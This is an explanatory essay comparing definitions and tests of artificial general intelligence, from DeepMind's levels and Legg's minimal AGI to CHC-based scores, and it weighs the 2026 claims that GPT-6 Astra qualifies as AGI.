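Astra is hard to place partly because the grid has nothing between narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead propose five levels of generality, one of which requires success across most human cognitive domains. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scheme as a response to the two-way split in Levels of AGI. More levels would describe an uneven system better, but someone would still have to list the domains.

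Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the people who deploy a system choose how much to let it do. At level 0, a person works without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker; at level 2, a consultant that summarises documents on request; and at level 3, a collaborator, such as a chess program that a player trains with. At level 4, the AI leads the work and people guide it. At level 5, it works on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one. For example, a driving instructor would still want a learner to steer, even if the car could drive itself.

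The definition in OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy. If a hospital had a system that could outperform its doctors at every diagnosis, but let it give a diagnosis only when a doctor asked, the system could still be an AGI on the DeepMind scale. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on whether "highly autonomous" describes what a system could do or what its owners allow it to do.

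### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, also uses a simpler scale. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined *minimal AGI* as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. A lower bar would include systems that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

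*Full AGI* would cover everything human minds can do, including their most exceptional achievements. A minimal AGI could plan a holiday or learn a newly invented card game. A full AGI could also devise a new theory of physics or compose a great symphony. No single person can do all of this, and superintelligence would go far beyond it. Legg expects minimal AGI to arrive years before full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

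Minimal AGI resembles Competent AGI, but is easier to achieve in one way and harder in another. It would not have to draft contracts, because most people can't, whereas Competent AGI would have to draft them about as well as the median lawyer if contracts are among the tasks. But Competent AGI is allowed to fail at some tasks, while minimal AGI must manage every task that people can typically do.

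Legg's proposed test has two stages. First, the system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people typically do. A single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team spends a month or two searching for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system for clues. If the team finds no such task, Legg would call the system a minimal AGI for practical purposes. The test has a stopping rule, which the learning-based definitions lacked. However, a more skilful team might still find a failure that the first missed.

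In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accused Legg of lowering the standard for AGI with a similar definition, based on typical human performance. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the opposite complaint, that some people call AGI a human-level milestone but require abilities almost no human has. Both complaints are reasonable. Typical human performance is a sensible standard for human-level intelligence, but a forecast of minimal AGI under that standard is not evidence that a machine will soon rival Einstein.

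Google DeepMind's usage is not entirely settled. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, with Legg as one of three directors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This could refer to what a typical brain can do, which would make it minimal AGI, or to the best that any brain has done, which would make it full AGI.

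### Coffee, a degree and a job

Older tests were more concrete. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the *coffee test* in a 2007 interview. According to a commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a robot must enter a random American home, make coffee with the machine it finds there and serve it to someone. The robot cannot have a built-in coffee maker.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes two tests as harder. In Goertzel's *robot college student test*, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed the *employment test* to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. His test is whether machines can do the jobs that people do for a living.

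The coffee test requires a robot to deal with an unfamiliar place, but a company could build one that did nothing else. Legg has the same objection to another proposal, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. A trading program might manage it without being able to do anything else, and most people would fail. The student test covers more, because a degree takes years and involves many kinds of task. The employment test covers the most. It is close to OpenAI's definition and shares the problem of deciding which jobs count.

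### Changing jobs, whole jobs and percentiles

The list of valuable jobs changes as machines take over work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did arithmetic. Machines now do arithmetic for almost nothing, so employers pay people to do very little of it. If the same happened to half of today's work, people would move to whatever machines still did badly, and they might again outperform machines at most of the work people were paid to do. A system could therefore keep improving for decades without meeting OpenAI's definition.

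One reply is to fix the list at a date, such as 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. That stops the target from moving, but machines can do much of the work on a fixed list without anyone thinking them intelligent. In 1800, for example, most people worked on farms, and self-driving tractors and harvesters could now do much of that work. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. To handle the added tasks, a system must be able to do work that its developers didn't prepare it for, so this approach restores some of the emphasis on learning in Voss's and Chollet's definitions.

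Another difficulty is that a system can do well at separate tasks and still do a whole job badly. Suppose a piece of office work has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete the work correctly only 36% of the time. Under the same conditions, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it correctly 82% of the time, though a test of single steps would show little difference between the two. Legg adds that an employer doesn't expect a new employee to know everything on the first day, but does expect the employee to learn. In December 2025 he thought AI systems were still poor at learning over long periods.

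People also make mistakes, but they keep their jobs because they notice many of them. Tests should therefore cover whole pieces of work, so that a system has the chance to catch its own errors. Morris and colleagues also want a benchmark to include open-ended and interactive tasks. They suspect that such tasks are closer to what people value in the real world than traditional tests are, though harder to turn into a benchmark. Tests like these would address much of the objection, but one long enough to resemble a year in a job would take about a year, and the developer would probably have released a newer model by then.

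Percentiles are hard to use because somebody has to test people as well as machines, and has to decide which people to test. A chess player who beats half of everyone who knows the rules might lose to nearly everyone at a tournament. Google DeepMind has since published a measurement procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which, according to 吴, compares models with a representative sample of people. This settles which people to test, but it also changes what a percentile measures. In a representative sample, anyone with a year of law school is near the top at contract law, so a system could beat almost the whole sample and still be worse than almost every lawyer.

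The comparison also depends on whether the people may use AI. Morris and colleagues argue that self-driving cars may be most fairly compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is how people now drive. If the same rule applied to office work, lawyers would be allowed to use Astra. The median lawyer would then improve every time Astra did, and Astra might never get far ahead.

### Ignoring how the system works

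Morris and colleagues judge AGI by "capabilities, not processes", so a system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious, to qualify. One reason is that scientists have no agreed way to test whether a machine is conscious. If the definition required consciousness, nobody could tell whether a system was AGI, even if machines could do every job in the world. Morris told Scientific American that how these systems produce their results remains an important scientific question, but that she and her colleagues wanted to acknowledge what was happening in practice.

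This approach also lets outsiders test a commercial model whose design is secret. It suits many practical purposes, since a translator who loses work to a machine loses the same income whether or not the machine understands French. It doesn't favour one design over another. A group of specialised programs that together did most human work could satisfy OpenAI's definition, which refers to "systems" and does not require a single model.

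If AGI is defined by the work a system can do, memorised answers can look like an ability to learn, a problem that Chollet's work points to. Testing the system on new tasks helps to tell the two apart, and examining its internals would too. Legg's second stage allows testers to do both. They may look inside the system for signs of weakness, but to disqualify it they must still find a task it can't do.

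## Can AGI be measured against the range of human mental abilities?

Anyone who defines AGI by the tasks a machine can do has to decide which tasks count. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they designed intelligence tests, and over the past century they have worked out a list of the main mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list to score AI systems from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", which corresponds to a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

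### A list of abilities from human test results

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after three psychologists. Researchers gave people many different mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. For example, if people who know a lot of words also tend to understand difficult passages, one ability may help with both. If vocabulary predicts less well how fast they can find every letter x on a page, that task probably takes a different ability.

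CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with the *g* factor at the top, a small number of broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch.

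Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A program with no body that was perfect at everything else would score 50% on that scale, but Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

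Hendrycks and colleagues divided the remaining abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The tasks below are examples of what a system must be able to do.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
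| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover the rule for sorting cards from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from a conversation earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
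| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's results were very uneven. It got full marks in mathematics and speech transcription, and it could produce ideas quickly. But it got no marks for discovering the card-sorting rule, for rhythm, or for avoiding invented facts. One question that tests for invented facts is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

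Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, which covers linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or event, and repeating something exactly after a delay. One task is to format a balance sheet according to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. A person who needed that explanation again every day would struggle to work as an accountant, even if they were good at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues call this weakness "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

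No official exam produces these scores. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let people grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, since a grader can reword them or write new ones. But two graders may score the same system differently.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the areas they test, not just someone with a college degree. Their sample questions cover calculus, the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Most graduates could probably answer some but not all of these questions.

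On the other hand, the definition does not clearly require a system to act on its own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the precise choice of whom to compare machines with, but points out that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system that only answered questions could be an AGI, even though it would not meet OpenAI's requirement of being "highly autonomous".

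No scores for 2026 models have appeared. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3, so it would probably beat GPT-5 at on-the-spot reasoning, but that success isn't evidence that it would remember a conversation from last week.

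### How much should one missing ability matter?

A system that scored 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, with long-term memory storage as the missing ability, and warn that such a system would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

A different kind of average would reveal the problem. The *geometric mean* of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that strength in one should not make up for the absence of another. His measure uses a family of averages:

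M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains.
- p determines how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average.
- When p is 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which M approaches as p gets close to 0.
- When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

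Fourati's final score is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, it gives these results:

| | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati calculates GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues reported. Its geometric mean is 16% instead of zero because Fourati replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working.

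Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a serious weakness, but his measure depends too much on whether a score is exactly zero. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage instead of zero and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but by his formula its coherence-based score would be about 55%, compared with 24% for GPT-5. Even a score of 1% on memory storage, which a tester could produce just by adding one very easy question, would raise the coherence-based score to about 36%.

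The result also depends on how one groups the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because it did well at speech, but taking a geometric mean within that domain as well brings the figure close to zero, because GPT-5 failed at rhythm. Fourati takes this as a sign that even 24% is too generous. It could equally mean that the method is too harsh, since a person with no sense of rhythm can still follow a conversation.

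Fourati cites GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as independent evidence for the 24% score. Those results were between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 tests only one kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 has since scored above 90% on it, which does not show that Opus 5 has nearly all human abilities.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

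Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) also divides human cognition into ten parts, which it calls faculties. Its list is quite different because it draws on neuroscience and the wider study of cognition as well as on mental testing. Eight of the faculties are basic, while problem solving and social cognition combine several others.

| Google DeepMind's faculty | Closest match in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues |
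|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation (producing text, speech or actions) | Parts of several domains, such as writing and drawing |
| Attention | No domain of its own |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | General knowledge; long-term memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) | No domain of its own |
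| Executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses) | Planning, within on-the-spot reasoning |
| Problem solving | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Understanding what others know, within on-the-spot reasoning |

DeepMind left speed off its list because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It wants testers to measure speed separately for every kind of task, since a self-driving car, for example, must recognise a hazard in time.

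Including metacognition is an improvement, because knowing what one doesn't know is useful in almost any job. A model with good metacognition would detect that its training data contained nothing about a South African campaign by Napoleon, and would report that instead of inventing a campaign.

DeepMind proposes testing each faculty with several kinds of task, keeping the questions private, and having an outside group check the results. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would attempt the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers would report what share of these people the system outperformed. They would not combine the results into a single AGI score.

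So far this is a plan. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives profiles only for three imaginary systems and says that there are no good tests for much of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google announced a public competition to create some of the missing tests when it published the plan.

One possible threshold for AGI would be a score above the human median on all ten faculties. Fewer than half of people would meet it. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The scores are related, so the real share would be higher.

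### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, similarly thinks an AGI should have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that it should be consistent. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he objected in February 2026 that AI systems could do impressive things but sometimes failed at simple mathematics.

Hassabis suggested a test far harder than anything on either list. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein arrived at in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI.

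Several teams have tried to build models for tests of this kind. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese news article that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes a model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One response stated that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea that explained the effect. Most responses, though, only imitated the language of old physics books.

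Another team trained a model on text dated before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of the documents had the wrong dates. Such errors are a serious problem for Hassabis's test, because a model that appeared to derive general relativity might have read about it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model of this type.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model trains on, so a model with that cutoff might fail because it had too little training data. The leading models cannot be tested this way, because their training data includes material on relativity.

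There are other reasons to think the task would be hard. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a way to invent new explanations. General relativity is a difficult case because Einstein had few observations to work from. 张 reports an experiment from July 2026 in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each.

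But that model was built for orbits, and general-purpose models have done better in other areas. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, though he said it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result is evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what they have read.

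A clear pass would be evidence of very high ability at one task, not of breadth. A system might derive general relativity but be unable to plan a holiday. Failure would be equally hard to interpret, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and did not find the theory. In Shane Legg's terms, the test is closer to a requirement for full AGI than for minimal AGI.

### Do human categories fit machines?

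CHC is a theory of how people differ from one another. An ability that nearly everyone has produces no differences in test scores, so factor analysis will not find it. For example, almost any adult who started a new job yesterday remembers it today, so a test of this would be very useful for comparing adults with GPT-5 but not with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues partly solve this problem by including easy questions about common sense and memory, which they chose with machines in mind. Other abilities may still be so widely shared that no test of human intelligence includes them.

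Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that abilities which go together in people don't always go together in machines. GPT-4, for example, got full marks for writing but none for guessing the missing letter in "do_r".

However, some evidence suggests that machines may have something like a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research which found that a variety of AI abilities rise together as developers use more computation in training. This does not show that machines' more specific abilities fall into the same ten groups as people's, and DeepMind's researchers think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines. They avoid separating short-term from long-term memory, for example, because that division reflects how the brain works.

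These objections weaken the claim that the ten domains are the natural parts of intelligence. They matter less if the list is just meant to make testers cover a wide range of abilities, because it can be useful for that even if a different list would have worked just as well.

### Can tools replace a missing ability?

A language model that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one with unreliable knowledge can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. Rereading the record takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

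DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how a system's parts work together and because the human brain also has specialised parts. But the paper acknowledges that improving the harness, the software around the model, makes the model seem more intelligent, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the web during a history exam, the exam tests its ability to search rather than its knowledge of history.

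The two positions are closer than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might itself be an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience, so their objection is mainly to additions that work badly.

Testers should take away a model's tools to see what the model lacks, but leave them in place when testing whether a whole system is an AGI. The second test should run long enough for workarounds to fail if the system is using tools to make up for a missing ability. For example, testers could explain a new balance-sheet format, give the system other work for a month, and then ask for a balance sheet without a reminder. If the system succeeds because it took good notes, that seems acceptable, since accountants take notes too. Notes may help less with a skill such as negotiation, which people learn mostly through practice.

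### Does a general machine need a human profile?

Machines already have some abilities that people lack. DeepMind's researchers mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. Hendrycks and colleagues give credit for generating images, but lidar earns no credit on either list, even where it might make up for a weakness. For example, a robot with poor eyesight could use lidar to find its way around a kitchen.

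DeepMind's researchers reply that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties probably could not do some things that most people can. That is plausible, but they also say researchers still need to find out how much each faculty matters for practical tasks.

How much a missing ability matters to general intelligence probably depends on the ability. Suppose a deaf lawyer scores zero on auditory processing and 100% in the other nine domains. The lawyer's ordinary average is 90% and the geometric mean is zero. A machine that scores zero on memory storage and 100% on everything else would get the same results. But the lawyer can learn a new area of law, change careers or take up chess, whereas the machine would forget each lesson before the next one.

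## Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, the company's president suggested that it might be the first AGI, and the head of its main chip supplier declared that AGI had arrived. Neither named a test that Astra had passed. Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI and, for several definitions, on the results of tests that nobody is known to have run.

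### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

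He had been vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes the post in full. In the rest of it, Huang congratulated OpenAI and cited Nvidia chip counts.

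The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". If so, he had a definition but no way to check whether a system met it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

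Huang has used several standards for AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia have also defined it as top-tier scores on professional exams. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) recounts that on 26 August, eleven days before his post, he told investors that AGI had already arrived "for many tasks", but called such milestones "kind of senseless". A system could pass every professional exam and still be very bad at running a company, so it matters which standard he had in mind.

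Huang also has a large financial interest in the answer. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. It also reports that his post was a reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Texas data centre, who had called the site's home town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

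People inside OpenAI gave different answers too. According to Huxiu, in the days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI, and chief research officer Mark Chen put it 80% of the way there. In an August conversation, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had suggested that society might have entered an AGI era without fully noticing (Achiam and Jaffee 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). Huxiu's commentator takes such disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, since people who mean different things by "AGI" can keep disagreeing whatever a system does.

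### Strong at mathematics, weaker at office work

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It concluded that no generally accepted test exists and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 games, the evidence is mostly benchmark scores that OpenAI reported. The comparison scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

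| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult tasks for agents | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and command-line work | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
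| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several benchmarks | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra solved almost all of a set of mathematics problems that few people could attempt, but scored less than 50% on office processes. This combination would be bizarre in a person. Without human scores for comparison, the results don't show whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, but they give OpenAI little reason to announce that it does.

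The last row weakens the case that Astra in particular reached AGI. Three Anthropic models that were already available had higher combined scores, so if overall performance on such benchmarks is the test, they had a better claim. Both companies have since released successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Reliability is another weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs the higher rate can therefore assign it only about a tenth as much work at a time.

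The best evidence for Brockman's view is Astra's ability to combine several kinds of skill in one job. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, asked for a website that recreates the Library of Alexandria in about 250 BC. Visitors can walk around it, read the scrolls and switch between historians' competing accounts of how the library was lost. Earlier models could write software or look up history, but Huxiu's commentator argues that they couldn't combine so many skills in one product. Astra also seems better at identifying missing information. In an OpenAI demonstration, someone changing careers requested a job-hunting website. The previous model built one in 13 minutes, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds with a question about which industry the person was moving into.

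Most of these examples come from OpenAI or from people it gave early access to, and OpenAI edited the clips in its demonstrations. Some of the mathematics is easier to check. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to prove a bound of 186.

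Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, remains sceptical. He told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure at a mental task would mean that Astra isn't a minimal AGI as Shane Legg defines it. Walsh didn't give an example, though, and nobody has announced the search for failures that Legg's test requires.

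### General since 2023, or not yet

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford gave a simpler argument that AGI had already arrived. They said the language models of the time were general because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The two compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that people now recognise as general-purpose even though it was weak by later standards. If the first example of a new kind of machine is usually a poor one, the mistakes of early language models are not evidence that the models lacked generality.

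Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since someone who can no longer speak or understand words after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. But he argues that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. If he is right, nothing decisive happened in September 2026.

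Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who both worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, think it requires more than breadth. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. On this view, Astra's 100,000 chips are evidence that it isn't truly intelligent. Bach's standard describes an elegant machine well, but people would fail it by definition, so it can't be a test of human-level ability.

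Goertzel's objection that Astra lacks a creative spark may hold for his own work. It is harder to defend for the prime-number result, which specialists had sought for years without success, unless "creative" excludes any discovery that builds on existing methods. That definition would also exclude nearly all human mathematics.

Continual learning is a more serious gap. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a real AGI would keep learning after its training ended. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system adapts to its user, and that models had gotten surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves. OpenAI says older models in Codex, its programming tool, condensed a long session into a summary whenever they ran out of room, and lost details each time, such as why an earlier fix had failed. It says Astra can keep notes and search the original record. This should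 help Astra finish a long project, but its launch results don't include a test comparable to a year in a job.

The sharpest general objection to the claim that AGI has arrived came months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues had argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, citing success at the Turing test among other evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

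Their main example from AI is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a good point, but it isn't really about hidden processes, because overconfidence is a fault in behavior that a test can detect. The experiment also used models older than Astra.

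Another part of their case is now weaker. They discounted AI solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. In September OpenAI put forward an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a well-known problem about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

That model was not Astra. The AGI Society reports that it was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI then used to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof therefore doesn't count towards whether *Astra* is AGI, but it can count towards whether *OpenAI* has AGI, because that question covers everything the company's systems do between them. People on both sides of the September argument could switch between these questions without noticing.

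### Ten tasks, eight to pass

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as objecting that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and was much more optimistic about AI. They agreed that if AI could do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence of generality.

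The bet has rules that most definitions of AGI lack. Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that ten completely separate systems can't divide the tasks among themselves, but some tailoring is allowed because people also need to prepare before writing a screenplay. Computing costs must be modest, on the order of a million dollars per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome and may take months to do so.

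There is no official tally yet. The table sets the tasks beside the most relevant evidence from OpenAI's announcements around Astra's release.

| Task | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh | None |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives | Astra scored at least 96% at retrieving details from very long texts |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | None |
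| Learn a new video game within hours | Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games, which are much simpler than most commercial ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | The legal-software company Harvey praised its legal work |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Write a book of Pulitzer Prize standard | None |
| Write a screenplay of Oscar standard | None |
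| Make a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize standard | OpenAI put forward an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

A judge who accepted every row with some evidence would count only six, and the evidence for one of those comes from a different model. A strict judge might accept none, because the tasks require reliability, and success with one proof doesn't establish success with "any published proof". On the public evidence, Astra hasn't met the standard, although for four of the tasks the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has reported trying them.

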